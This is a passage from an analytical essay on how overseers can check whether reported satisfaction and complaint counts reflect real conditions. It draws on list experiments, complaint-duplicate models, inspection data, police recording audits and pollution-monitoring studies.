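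Another finding from the Chinese surveys is harder to dismiss. Of the people who said they would not join a protest, only 8 per cent gave fear as the reason when asked directly, but on the lists, nearly 40 per cent of respondents agreed that fear would stop them. Undercounting cannot explain the rise, because it makes agreement look too low. Careless answering doesn't explain it well either. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, which pulls every estimate towards 50 per cent, but about three quarters of respondents would have had to answer at random to lift 8 per cent to 40. The comparison is still flawed, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while the lists let them agree with both.

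Results from other list experiments in China vary. One in a face-to-face survey in 2012–13 showed little or no falsification, and another on trust in local and central government found gaps of 5 to 14 points. A third found that people overstated their support, but its online respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the population. Most of the list experiments suggest that people overstate their support, but the estimates differ too much to give any single figure much weight.

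### A purge in the middle of a survey

*Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2013) used the timing of a political purge instead of a list experiment. In 2006 the Communist Party purged Shanghai's leadership during a nationwide survey, so interviewers questioned some residents before the purge and others after it. Jiang and Yang combined questions that asked openly about support for the authorities into one measure, and less obviously political questions into another, from which they inferred what people really thought.

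In a later version of the paper, Jiang and Yang (2015) report that openly expressed support rose sharply after the purge, but the indirect measure of support did not rise with it. If the survey had asked only direct questions, the purge would have appeared to increase public support.

Residents may have expressed more support because they were glad to see corrupt officials go, but then their answers to the indirect questions should have improved too. This inference depends on the quality of the indirect questions, since someone may think poorly of local government and still sincerely approve of the national leadership for stepping in. The people interviewed afterwards must also resemble those interviewed before, which researchers can check for age or education but not for everything.

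This design is more useful to an overseer than a list experiment in one respect, because it uses a change over time. Much the same pattern appears when an office threatens to cut off troublesome tenants and its satisfaction score then rises. If the same tenants' answers about damp, heating and repairs have not improved, the threat is a better explanation for the rise than improved service.

### How large the bias is, and what it costs to measure

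Blair and colleagues collected list experiments from 1984 through 2017 and compared them with direct questions on the same subjects. Their main analysis covers 264 experiments. People usually concealed less than researchers had feared. To their surprise, Blair and colleagues found almost no concealment, on average, of prejudice over race, religion and sexual orientation. But people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14.2 points across 21 experiments, and understated their opposition by about 8 points across 13.

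The biases behind these averages vary widely. For support for authoritarian governments, Blair and colleagues expect about half of all true biases to lie between 4.5 and 23.9 points. They also had to use lists to estimate the error in direct questions, so if the undercounting seen in Russia was common, some of the 14 points is error in the lists. An average can also hide concealment. If half the residents of a city overstate their satisfaction by ten points to please the council, and the other half understate it by ten because their neighbours hate the council, the overall gap is zero.

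Lists are also very imprecise, and the reason is easy to see from the formula for their variance. With *N* people split evenly between the two lists, it is

[*p*(1 − *p*) + 4*V* + 4*C*] / (*N* − 1)

where *p* is the true share who agree with the sensitive statement, *V* is the variance of the count of harmless statements, and *C* is the covariance between that count and the sensitive answer. Blair and colleagues put *p* at 0.5 and used the averages from past experiments, 0.75 for *V* and 0.025 for *C*. The top line is then 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.35, and nearly all of it comes from bicycles and newspapers. For a direct question with a bias of ten points it is 0.24. The list is therefore about 14 times as variable, and would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

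Asking directly and accepting some dishonesty is often better than using a list experiment. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects some of the published figures, a list experiment with 1,000 people comes closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people the threshold is 3.9 points. A study of 1,000 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that people are concealing something only if the bias exceeds 16 points. Blair and colleagues found that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate figure.

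List experiments are nearly always too imprecise for a city to track satisfaction from year to year. If a city surveys 2,000 people each year and the estimate rises from 70 to 75 per cent, the margin of error on that rise is about 11 points either way. Giving every respondent two lists with different harmless statements halves the variance, but a five-point change would still fall within the margin of error. A city would do better to run one large list experiment occasionally, with a placebo, to learn roughly how far it can trust its ordinary survey.

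Whoever runs a survey can also work out beforehand where people are likely to conceal their views. Blair and colleagues propose that people shade their answers only when they have in mind someone who might learn the answer, would prefer a particular one, and could penalise them for giving another. A benefit claimant whose own caseworker rings to ask how the service was has a strong reason to be polite, while a passenger filling in an anonymous card about a bus has very little. Having an outside body run the claimant's survey without recording names would remove most of the problem without adding noise to the results, provided that claimants trust the arrangement.

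People who are afraid to criticise may also decline to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) therefore compares how often people refuse or say "don't know" on questions about the regime and on political questions that are not sensitive. If 3 per cent of tenants skip a question about the bus service and 15 per cent skip the one about their landlord, the 12-point difference is a rough sign of reticence. Some tenants may have no opinion of the landlord, but the comparison needs only data that any survey already contains.

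### Having a say without having any influence

If these checks show that people mean what they say, they may be satisfied because they got what they needed, but experiments on fairness have found that people can also be satisfied for other reasons.

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which 179 undergraduates worked on a task towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it could not change the goal, and the rest had no chance to speak. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

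The experimenters also gave some students information relevant to the task, others irrelevant information and others none. The relevant information made the procedure seem fairer as well. Such an explanation may be legitimate, like the water company showing a customer her meter. It differs from a hearing that comes too late, but both raise the fairness score.

The chance to speak may make a procedure seem fairer even to people who don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having that chance predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, while actually speaking did not. With only 100 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of speaking. Still, the result suggests that an office might improve its ratings by opening a feedback page, even if hardly anybody uses it.

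These were students with little at stake, and someone about to lose a flat may be less impressed by a chance to comment. In a review of this literature, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that people's satisfaction with a decision's result depends more on whether they think the result was fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure. They also argue that procedure matters most when the outcome is bad. This should worry an overseer, because it means that courteous treatment raises ratings most among people who lost, including those who should have won.

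Surveys can ask people to judge a result separately from the institution responsible for it. Tenants asked "Are you satisfied with the housing office?" may judge how the office treated them, while those asked "Are you satisfied with the state of your flat?" are more likely to judge the outcome. If answers about the office improve for three years but answers about the flat don't change, tenants are probably responding to better manners. Even the question about the flat measures only what tenants feel, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld say explicitly that their concern is perceptions of justice, not any objective definition of it.

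Robert MacCoun's 2005 review, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, examines the political implications, and its subtitle calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. Research that helps a well-meaning authority treat people decently can also help a cynical one win their cooperation without giving them anything. Even a manager who isn't cynical will naturally hold more hearings after finding that a friendly hearing raises satisfaction as much as a repair. An automated administrator could offer such hearings to everyone.

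The usual reply is that being heard has value in itself. Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people read the way an authority treats them as a sign of whether they count as full members of the group. On that view, the students who spoke after the goal was fixed were not fooled, because being listened to was worth something even then. This is partly right. A respectful hearing, like an official apology, can be part of the redress when someone has complained of being treated with contempt, but it is no part of the redress for a complaint about damp.

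The reply is also weaker where the office misleads people about what the hearing can do. A tenant may want to have her say even if she knows the decision is final, but if she believes she can change it when nobody will read her statement, she is satisfied partly because of a false belief. An overseer can check the files for this. If 10,000 tenants gave statements before decisions about their rent and not one decision changed, the statements were probably as ineffective as those of the students who spoke afterwards. Every draft decision may have been correct, so someone independent should reopen a random sample.

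An office could also run an experiment of its own to learn what its satisfaction score responds to. Most housing offices have a queue for repairs anyway, so they can choose by lot who gets a repair this month, and separately choose who gets a long, attentive phone call. Invented scores for the four groups might look like this:

| | Repair next quarter | Repair this month |
|---|---|---|
| Short call | 40% satisfied | 65% satisfied |
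| Long call | 60% satisfied | 75% satisfied |

The long call alone adds 20 points. Repairing four fifths of the flats while keeping calls short also adds 20, because a repair adds 25 points among tenants who get short calls. If satisfaction in the whole city now rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the office cannot tell from the score whether long calls or repairs caused the rise. This evidence comes from the office's own tenants rather than from students. Had the long call added only two points, the same rise would have been fairly good evidence of repairs, as long as nobody had found a more persuasive kind of call.

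### Contentment that is sincere and induced

A list experiment can show that a person would give a different answer if it were safe, but not why she holds her private view. The 2015 memo by Frye and colleagues ends on this point. They thought Russians were mostly telling pollsters what they really thought of Putin, but that pro-Kremlin media might still have shaped those opinions.

In later experiments in Russia, researchers varied what people in four surveys learned about Putin's popularity, and support for him changed accordingly. Using list experiments, they found no sign that people who had read less flattering information were falsifying their answers, so these people really did support him less. Believing that everyone else is content can make a person sincerely more content, whether or not the belief is true. A city might therefore improve next year's satisfaction score by publishing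 an excellent one this year.

To study induced contentment, researchers have to change the conditions under which people form their views. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave people in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news. But temporary encouragement to read it led to a lasting increase in how much of it they read, and those who read it substantially changed their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and intended behaviour. Their earlier attitudes had therefore depended partly on what they could not read or had not thought to read.

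This comes close to the counterfactual that Lukes asked for, since it shows what similar people think when one form of power over them is weaker. It also has the usual difficulty that the researchers introduced their own influence by encouraging people to read particular things. And a change of mind does not by itself show which view was better founded, since foreign newspapers can mislead too.

Few overseers could run such an experiment, and even a successful one would show only what people's contentment depends on. Imagine two cities in which 80 per cent of tenants are satisfied, both when asked directly and in a well-designed list experiment. One city has repaired its damp flats, while the other has persuaded its tenants over ten years that old buildings are always damp. Tenants in both cities could give the same answers, but a surveyor with a damp meter could quickly tell the cities apart.

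## What complaint records reveal about problems and about silence

Sending someone with a damp meter to every flat is expensive, but most cities already keep records of complaints. As the accounting model showed, a count of complaints alone cannot distinguish fewer problems from less reporting. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, note that researchers can do so only by adding an assumption. Researchers have found some believable ones.

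### What duplicate reports show

When a branch falls across a pavement, several people may report it. Cities often log the later reports as duplicates so that they don't send two crews to one branch. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, realised that these duplicates are evidence of how often people stay silent about problems. Once the first report has shown that the branch is there, the speed at which more reports follow shows how readily people there report that kind of problem.

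In their model, an incident begins at an unobserved time and stays open for *T* days. While it is open, people report it independently at an average rate of λ reports a day (a Poisson process). The chance that nobody reports the incident before it closes is then e^(−λ*T*), and the average wait for a first report would be 1/λ days if the incident stayed open long enough.

Suppose 100 branches fall in a year and each stays on the ground for 10 days. If each branch draws an average of 0.2 reports a day, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − e^(−2), so the city learns of about 86 branches. If the rate drops to 0.05, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), and the city learns of only about 39. The city has fixed nothing, but its count of reported branches has fallen by more than half. The count would have fallen just as far if the reporting rate had stayed at 0.2 and the city had pruned its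 trees so that only 45 branches fell.

| | Starting point | People report less | Fewer branches fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Reports per branch per day | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Branches reported at least once | 86 | 39 | 39 |
| Duplicate reports | 114 | 11 | 51 |
| Total days open after the first report | 568 | 213 | 255 |
| Duplicates per day | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The count of reported branches is 39 whether people report less or fewer branches fall, but the duplicates are very different. Dividing them by the days on which they could have arrived recovers the reporting rate:

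estimated reporting rate = duplicate reports ÷ days under observation after the first report

Timing has to start after the first report because a branch with no reports never enters the records. An analyst who averaged reports per recorded branch would see a fall from 2.3 to 1.3 and would think readiness to report had dropped by less than half, when it had dropped by three quarters.

It also matters when the counting stops. An analyst who always stopped just before the second report would never count a duplicate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is still valid if the start and end of the counting period depend on the reporting rate only through the reports received so far. The researchers could therefore stop counting at the inspection, or after 100 days if nobody had come, even though cities often send an inspector sooner when more people call.

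An overseer who knows the reporting rate and roughly how long incidents stay open can estimate what share of incidents people report, and from that how many occurred. If people report 39 fallen branches, about 100 fell if that share is 39 per cent, or about 45 if it is 86 per cent.

### Trees in New York

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New York's parks department received between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They used anonymised caller details to remove repeat reports by the same person, because these would not be independent. That and other cleaning left 81,638 incidents. They let the reporting rate vary with the type of problem, the state of the tree, the risk an inspector assigned to it, and the location.

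People reported dangerous problems much faster than minor ones. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average wait before anyone told the city was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For roots damaging a sewer or pavement, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. People in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as people in Queens. Places with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger white population tended to report faster, even after the researchers allowed for population density.

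A city's own performance figures leave out these waits if they measure response time from when somebody calls. The city dealt with the highest-risk tree incidents within about 2 days of their estimated start in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. The number of recorded incidents did not reveal this difference, and areas with more recorded incidents per tree had slightly lower reporting rates.

The results for Chicago, based on about 949,000 requests to the transport and water departments, were broadly similar. Residents reported urgent problems such as open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting rates varied widely between neighbourhoods. Some of the links with income and other characteristics differed from New York's, so an overseer should not apply one city's correction to another.

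Liu and colleagues checked their estimates of reporting delays using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020. The parks department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. Since most of the damage happened that afternoon, the researchers knew roughly how long each report had taken. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, but for single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore much better at comparing districts or years than at estimating how long a particular tree went unreported.

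The estimated rate also depends heavily on how the model treats incidents that never attract duplicate reports. The model put about two thirds of incidents in a group that could generate only one report, perhaps because the request was personal, such as pruning a tree for building work, or because an inspector had marked the spot. This fits the data better than assuming everyone else kept quiet, but it means the rate is estimated from the remaining third.

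Liu and colleagues compared places, but an overseer could use the same calculation to compare years. If reported potholes halve while duplicates keep arriving at the old rate, there are probably fewer potholes. If the rate of duplicates has collapsed, people are probably reporting less. Before drawing either conclusion, the overseer should check whether the city has changed how it handles duplicates. A public map of known potholes would discourage second reports without making people less willing to make a first one, as would an automated operator that tells callers "we already know about that one" and logs nothing. A campaign of invented reports would push the rate up. If nobody on a street ever reports a pothole, the method provides no information about that street.

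This method also works only for problems that several unconnected people can see. Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat. A wrongly refused benefit is an even clearer case, because only the applicant knows about it. If she writes three times, her letters show that she is persistent, not that other people would have written. Many decisions an automated administrator might make, such as those on benefits, permits and tax bills, are private in this sense, so there are no duplicate reports to count when the people affected stay silent.

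### Comparing complaints with buildings and streets

An overseer looking for private problems, or for problems on streets where nobody complains, needs to compare the complaint records with another source. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) did this for heating in New York in *Equity in 311 Reporting*. Owners of rented buildings there must provide heat from October to May, and tenants can complain to the city's 311 line if they don't. The researchers trained a model on official heating violations from 2013 to 2016, using features such as a building's age, value and boiler. They used it to predict which of about 140,000 buildings would have a violation in the winter of 2016–17, then checked whether anybody in those buildings had complained.

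In 19,317 buildings (13.8 per cent), the model predicted a violation but no tenant complained. These buildings were concentrated in areas with higher unemployment and more people who spoke limited English. In another 7,498 buildings, tenants complained although the model predicted no violation. These tended to be in areas with higher rents and incomes.

The larger figure is an unreliable count of cold buildings whose tenants don't complain. The model flagged 24 per cent of the buildings for a single winter, while inspectors had issued heating violations to about 5 per cent over the whole of the earlier period. Either inspectors miss most of the cold buildings or, more likely given the model's 75 per cent accuracy, the model flags many warm ones. It may also miss cold buildings where tenants never complain, because if inspectors mostly find violations by following up complaints, the model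 has partly learned where tenants complain.

The complaints were still informative. The study's totals imply that tenants complained in 43 per cent of the buildings that the model flagged and in 7 per cent of the rest, so a cold building was probably much more likely to produce a complaint than a warm one. But the figures cannot show whether any particular building without complaints was cold.

In a later study, *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2021) replaced the prediction with a measurement. They used the scores that Kansas City's public works staff gave nearly 30,000 stretches of street after inspecting them, with a newly paved street scoring 100. Kontokosta and Hong calculated how many complaints each neighbourhood would produce if complaints rose in proportion to street damage, street length and the number of properties, and classed neighbourhoods that produced fewer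 as under-reporting.

Streets in the under-reporting neighbourhoods scored 48 on average (43 in one of the paper's tables), against 68 in the over-reporting ones. This gap is less damning than it sounds, because it is partly built into the formula. A neighbourhood scoring 40 has to produce twice as many complaints as one scoring 70 to count as reporting normally, so bad streets alone make a neighbourhood more likely to be classed as under-reporting.

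A better comparison in the same paper sorts neighbourhoods by income instead. Streets in the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods and in the next poorest were about equally bad, with scores of 49.8 and 48.9. When Kontokosta and Hong divided a year's pothole repairs in proportion to complaints, the poorest quarter got 1.06 repairs per mile and the next quarter got 1.57. People in the slightly better-off neighbourhoods therefore complained about potholes roughly 50% more often, even though their streets were in much the same state.

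Kansas City had also surveyed more than 21,000 residents about their satisfaction. People in the under-reporting neighbourhoods rated street maintenance 2.15 out of 5, while those in the over-reporting neighbourhoods rated it 2.91. These ratings matched the inspectors' findings about which streets were worse, but the complaint records did not. Residents who rarely complained about their streets were still dissatisfied with them, so in the terms used earlier, the share felt was high and the share voiced was low.

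These residents did, however, complain more than others about dangerous and neglected properties, which they had more of. Kontokosta and Hong think that people with serious problems save their complaints for those. If so, complaints about potholes could fall because something worse had happened nearby, and readiness to report has to be estimated separately for each kind of problem.

*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, by Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, takes this comparison much further by joining 9.6 million New York complaints from 2021 to 2023, covering 139 types of problem, to about a million inspection results for five types, including streets, parks and rats. Their model estimates conditions in each area and how the chance of a complaint depends on both those conditions and the people who live there.

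They left out inspections made in response to complaints. For rats, where the city's data do not give the reason for a visit, they kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors had visited many buildings in the same area. The comparison depends on this step, because if inspectors go only where people have complained, they never find problems where people keep quiet, and every silent area appears to be in good condition.

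The model's predictions of later inspection results had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results when it used both inspections and complaints, but only 0.10 when it used complaints alone. Complaints from the same later period, used directly, had a correlation of only 0.02. Most of the improvement came from the inspections. Complaints helped mainly for rats, and mainly when inspections were scarce.

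The other 134 types of problem had no inspections, so the model assumed that people's readiness to report them resembled the average for the five inspected types. That is a large assumption, given that the same Kansas City neighbourhoods rarely complained about streets but often complained about dangerous buildings. An overseer can more safely conclude that even a modest number of inspections, chosen without regard to complaints, can show how far complaint records differ from actual conditions.

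### What happens to complaints after a repair

Repairs can raise complaints as well as reduce them, as in the earlier example where they encouraged people to voice more of their problems.

*The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, by Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, examines whether people whose first report of a local problem led to a repair were more likely to send another. It uses almost 400,000 reports that about 155,000 people made between 2007 and 2013 on FixMyStreet, a British website that forwards reports of potholes, broken street lamps and similar problems to the local council.

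Users themselves record most of the repairs on the website, and anyone who returns to mark a pothole as fixed is already active and likely to report again. Simply comparing people with and without repairs would therefore mislead. Sjoberg and colleagues left out people who had marked their own problem as fixed and looked at repairs that the council or another user had marked within 35 days. They estimated that 18.2 per cent of people with such a repair sent another report in the following year, compared with 11.6 per cent of those without one.

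The researchers do not call this a proven effect. People who write clear reports may both get more repairs and report more often, although accounting for whether they attached a photograph and for the detailed type of problem made little difference. Nobody checked whether the repairs had happened.

The figures also show that one person's silence is weak evidence of whether their problem was fixed. About 88 per cent of people whose problem was not marked as fixed never reported again that year, and neither did about 82 per cent of those who got a repair. A council that took the first group's silence for satisfaction would have overlooked problems that, according to the website's records, were still there.

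Laura Trucco's *Broken Cities* (2017) has stronger evidence, because she persuaded the Buenos Aires government to choose at random which pavements to repair first. The study covered 1,096 blocks where a resident had complained about the pavement and the city had not yet acted. The city repaired 509 of them early, between September 2015 and January 2016, while the other 587 waited. Trucco then counted new complaints on these blocks and on neighbouring ones, leaving out any about faulty pavement repairs.

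In the month after repairs began, complaints rose by 20 to 22 per cent. Trucco calculates that if the city had started to repair all 1,096 blocks, complaints from those blocks and their neighbours would have risen from 2,383 to 2,922 in a month, or about one extra complaint for every two pavements. An official with a target to cut complaints would have looked worse for making the repairs residents had asked for.

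The new complaints came mostly from people who had not complained since January 2013, when the records began to identify callers. Those who had made the original complaint did not ask for anything else, though some wrote in again about the quality of the repair. On FixMyStreet, by contrast, the same people came back. Both findings can be right, since Trucco followed people for only a month and FixMyStreet users had a year to find another problem. But the rise in Buenos Aires is more useful to an overseer, because it shows that neighbours who had been silent had problems they were willing to report.

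Trucco tested whether the city's repairs raised complaints simply by making people look at the pavement. Repairs by gas, water and other utility companies should draw the same attention but show nothing about the city's willingness to help, and they had no effect on complaints. Complaints also rose more when the city had responded faster. Both results suggest that people had changed their minds about whether complaining was worth it.

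In her model, a resident complains if *πM* is at least *c*, where *π* is the resident's estimate of the chance that the city will act, *M* is what the repair is worth to the resident and *c* is the cost of complaining. If a repair is worth £50 to a resident and complaining costs her £5 in time and annoyance, she complains as long as she thinks the chance is at least 10 per cent. If years of neglect lower her estimate to 5 per cent, she stops complaining, although she wants the repair as much as ever.

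In the model, officials also have more to gain from fixing an area's problems when more people there ask for repairs, so fewer complaints lead to fewer repairs, which lead to fewer complaints. Trucco shows that a city can get stuck in this state, with officials receiving no complaints because residents expect no repairs. Its complaint records would look much like those of a city with very few problems. A short burst of repairs may not be enough to change this, and in Buenos Aires the rise in complaints faded after the first month.

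More complaints are not necessarily a sign of success, because complaints also rise when streets get worse. A city that repaired everything would eventually run out of problems for people to report, though Trucco's few months of data could not show this. Rising call volumes in Beijing could reflect either successful repairs or worsening conditions. An overseer can learn more by asking when each problem began, as with the damp flats earlier, and whether the callers are new and live near recent repairs.

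### Complaints as a sign of trust

Some governments have drawn a similar conclusion about why people complain. In *What the Party Wanted to Know*, Dimitrov (2014) studied how the Communist Party in Bulgaria found out what people thought before 1989, when it could learn very little from elections. His main source was about 2,000 files from the Party's centre for information and sociology. Historians had assumed these files were lost until someone found a closet full of them during routine repairs at the state archive in Sofia.

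Dimitrov argues that complaints served the purpose that elections serve in dictatorships where elections are contested. Officials analysed them to find policies that local administrators were carrying out badly and to track corruption. They also used them to monitor how much people trusted the regime, so a fall in complaints could be a bad sign. A woman who writes to the Party about her leaking roof presumably thinks the Party might fix it. If she and thousands of others stop writing while their roofs still leak, the leaders lose information about the roofs and one of the few signs that people still expected their help.

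However, a complaint is weak evidence of trust. In a state that owned the housing and controlled the newspapers, people may have written to the Party because they had nobody else to write to. Leaders who took every rise in complaints as a sign of trust would have been as badly misled as a city that takes every fall as good news.

### When the office does not write it down

All these methods assume that the office records every complaint it receives. In the best-known case where this assumption failed, police in England and Wales often did not record crimes that people reported to them. This came to light because there was a second set of figures, from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a large sample of people whether they have been victims of crime in the past year and whether they told the police. The survey misses some offences, such as murder and most crimes against businesses,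 but its figures for burglary and assault do not depend on what police officers chose to record.

With both sources, an overseer can estimate the share of reported crimes that the police record. Suppose the survey implies 1,000 burglaries in a county, victims say they reported 600, and the police recorded 480, or 80 per cent of those reported. If the survey figures are the same five years later but the police record only 360, recorded burglary has fallen by a quarter because the police now record only 60 per cent of reports.

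The national figures showed a similar pattern. In January 2013 the Office for National Statistics reported that, for comparable offences, police-recorded crime had been falling faster than survey estimates for several years. Later that year serving and former officers told a parliamentary committee that colleagues downgraded offences or left them out, partly because of targets. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" designation from the police figures. The government kept publishing them as official statistics, but without the regulator's assurance of their quality.

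The police inspectorate then compared reports from the public with the crimes that forces had recorded. In November 2014 it estimated that the police were failing to record 19 per cent of the crimes people reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33 per cent for violent offences and 26 per cent for sexual offences. The inspectors blamed poor supervision, heavy workloads and officers who did not know the rules, as well as pressure to keep the numbers down.

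Recording then improved, and recorded violence rose steeply over the following years while the survey showed no comparable rise. Anyone who had only the police figures would have seen a wave of violence, though much of the increase came from better recording. By May 2024, when the Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the figures, the inspectorate's estimate of the share of reported crime that the police recorded had risen to about 92 per cent, but the police figures had still not regained their accreditation.

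The inspectors could do this work because forces kept logs of calls and incidents separately from the register of crimes. If a complaints office logs a call only after deciding that it counts as a complaint, inspectors have no record of the calls it rejected and can't check those decisions. They also can't check an automated hotline's summaries of conversations if the hotline deletes the recordings.

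## Measuring the problem itself with sensors, inspections and audits

Surveys and complaint records include only problems that somebody has noticed. People may notice more problems as their conditions improve, and then the figures rise even though conditions are getting better.

The economist Amartya Sen (2002), in *Health*, compared how much illness people reported in different Indian states with how long they lived. Kerala, in the south, had the highest life expectancy in India, about 74 years, and nearly all young people there could read, yet its people reported by far the most illness of any state. Bihar, in the east, had short lives, poor schools and poor clinics, and the lowest rate of reported illness. Across India, people in states with higher life expectancy almost always reported more illness. Americans reported even more of the same diseases than Keralites did, so ranking the three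 places by reported illness would make Bihar look the healthiest and the United States the sickest.

Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and doctors learn which symptoms are treatable, while people who grow up among untreated diseases take the same symptoms as normal. In terms of the accounting model, Bihar had a low share felt. The pattern was not an accident of one survey. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) finds Kerala well above the national average across the years and Bihar far below it. Kerala also had the lowest infant and child mortality, according to *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*

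However, people can live longer without being healthier. A clinic that keeps diabetics alive increases the number of people living with diabetes, so some of the extra illness reported in Kerala may have been real. Sen says the pattern also holds among people of the same age, which rules out the explanation that Keralites reported more illness simply because more of them were old. Medical examinations of a random sample of people in both states would give a better answer than death records, because they would measure illness itself.

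Other researchers think Sen's argument has made people too suspicious of self-reports. *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) tests self-reports by comparing social groups. Poorer people usually have worse health, so self-reports deserve more trust if poorer people also report more illness. But self-reports could pass this test within each state and still mislead in a comparison of Kerala with Bihar, because neighbours share clinics and schools that people in another state do not have. *'In general, how do you feel today?'*, a study of ageing in India, defends self-reports on the ground that people's view of their own health largely determines whether they seek care. That is a good reason to ask them, but their answers do not measure how well the health service works. If Bihar opened a thousand good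 clinics, for example, reported illness might well rise while fewer people died.

### Whether complaining reduces pollution

Checking whether a government fixes what people complain about requires a measure of the problem that depends on neither the complainants nor the officials. China has one for industrial pollution. By 2020 it required 24,620 major polluting plants to have meters that recorded their emissions every hour, and anyone could look up the readings online. Even so, more than a third of the plants broke their emissions limits in 2019. Local regulators must confirm a violation on site before they can punish it, and they want local industry to grow.

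Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, used these meters in a nationwide experiment from May to December 2020. They randomly assigned the plants to three groups. When a plant in the control group exceeded its limit, they did nothing. When a plant in the private group exceeded its limit, a volunteer complained privately by sending the local environmental bureau a direct message, using the official website or hotline, or calling the plant. For plants in the public group, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the bureau. The private and public complaints used nearly the same words, so any difference in their effects should come from the publicity.

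| | No complaint | Private complaint | Public complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plants | 1/7 | 5/7 | 1/7 |
| Chance that a plant breaks a limit on a given day | 0.94% | 0.71% | about 0.36% |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration in emissions, compared with no complaint | | slightly lower, possibly by chance | 12.2% lower |
| Organic pollution in waste water, compared with no complaint | | slightly lower, possibly by chance | 3.7% lower |

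Public complaints cut violations by about 62 per cent and private ones by about 24 per cent. Most of the improvement came from plants that had broken their limits shortly before the experiment. Plants in the public group often ended up emitting less than 40 per cent of the limit. Buntaine and colleagues had accompanied inspectors on some visits and seen that almost all the large plants already had the equipment to clean their emissions, but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Running it was expensive, but the same pressure might have achieved less if each plant had needed to build a new treatment works.

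The officials told the researchers that a key aim of their work was to prevent unrest over pollution, and that they watched social media for signs of it. To test how much this mattered, the researchers hired a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts. Officials were about 40 per cent more likely to reply to those posts, wrote replies twice as long, and were nearly 65 per cent more likely to document an inspection. Either a long reply or an inspection might please a complainant, but only the inspection is likely to make a plant switch its equipment back on.

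A government that wants less dissatisfaction may therefore achieve it through redress. But officials did less about violations when complaints were private than when they were public, even though random assignment had made the plants in the two groups alike. In the ministry's own records, several private complaints about a violation did no more good than one. That comparison was not part of the experiment, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the idea that officials cared whether anger might spread. A call to a hotline is a private complaint, so it carries little threat of spreading anger.

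Plants could have responded to the complaints by tampering with their meters. Buntaine and colleagues looked for suspicious gaps and unusually low readings, and found no more of either at plants that received complaints than at other plants. They also compared readings from public air-quality stations, which the plants could not tamper with. These stations recorded about 3.5 per cent less sulphur dioxide in cities where 95 per cent of plants had been assigned to receive complaints about any violation than in cities where 70 per cent had.

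This last check is weaker than it sounds, because the difference is only marginally significant and is larger than the direct effect of the complaints can explain. The additional plants were a quarter of all the plants, so even if each had cut its emissions by 12.2 per cent, the total would have fallen by only about 3 per cent. Most of them were also in the private group, where the effect was much smaller. Other plants may have become more careful too, but the plants' own meters showed no clear difference in sulphur dioxide between the two sets of cities. Chance probably exaggerated the result. The stations still give some reassurance, because their readings show no sign that the air failed to improve while the meters recorded lower emissions.

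### What happened when cities stopped reporting their own air pollution

Officials can more easily distort a measurement they take themselves. Until about 2012, Chinese cities counted their own "Blue Sky Days", and researchers found signs of manipulation in the number of days with pollution just inside the cutoff. Between 2013 and 2015, China built a national network of about 1,500 automated air-monitoring stations.

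Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to ten micrometres across) that cities reported just before and just after they automated their monitoring. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. There is no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a new monitor takes over, and because cities automated on different days, a single dust storm or national policy could not explain a jump in all of them. If the automated readings were right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35/135).

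In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities whose air was dirtier to begin with. This pattern is harder to explain if new instruments simply read higher than old ones. Cities with dirtier air had more pollution to hide, and a purely technical difference would not obviously depend on income.

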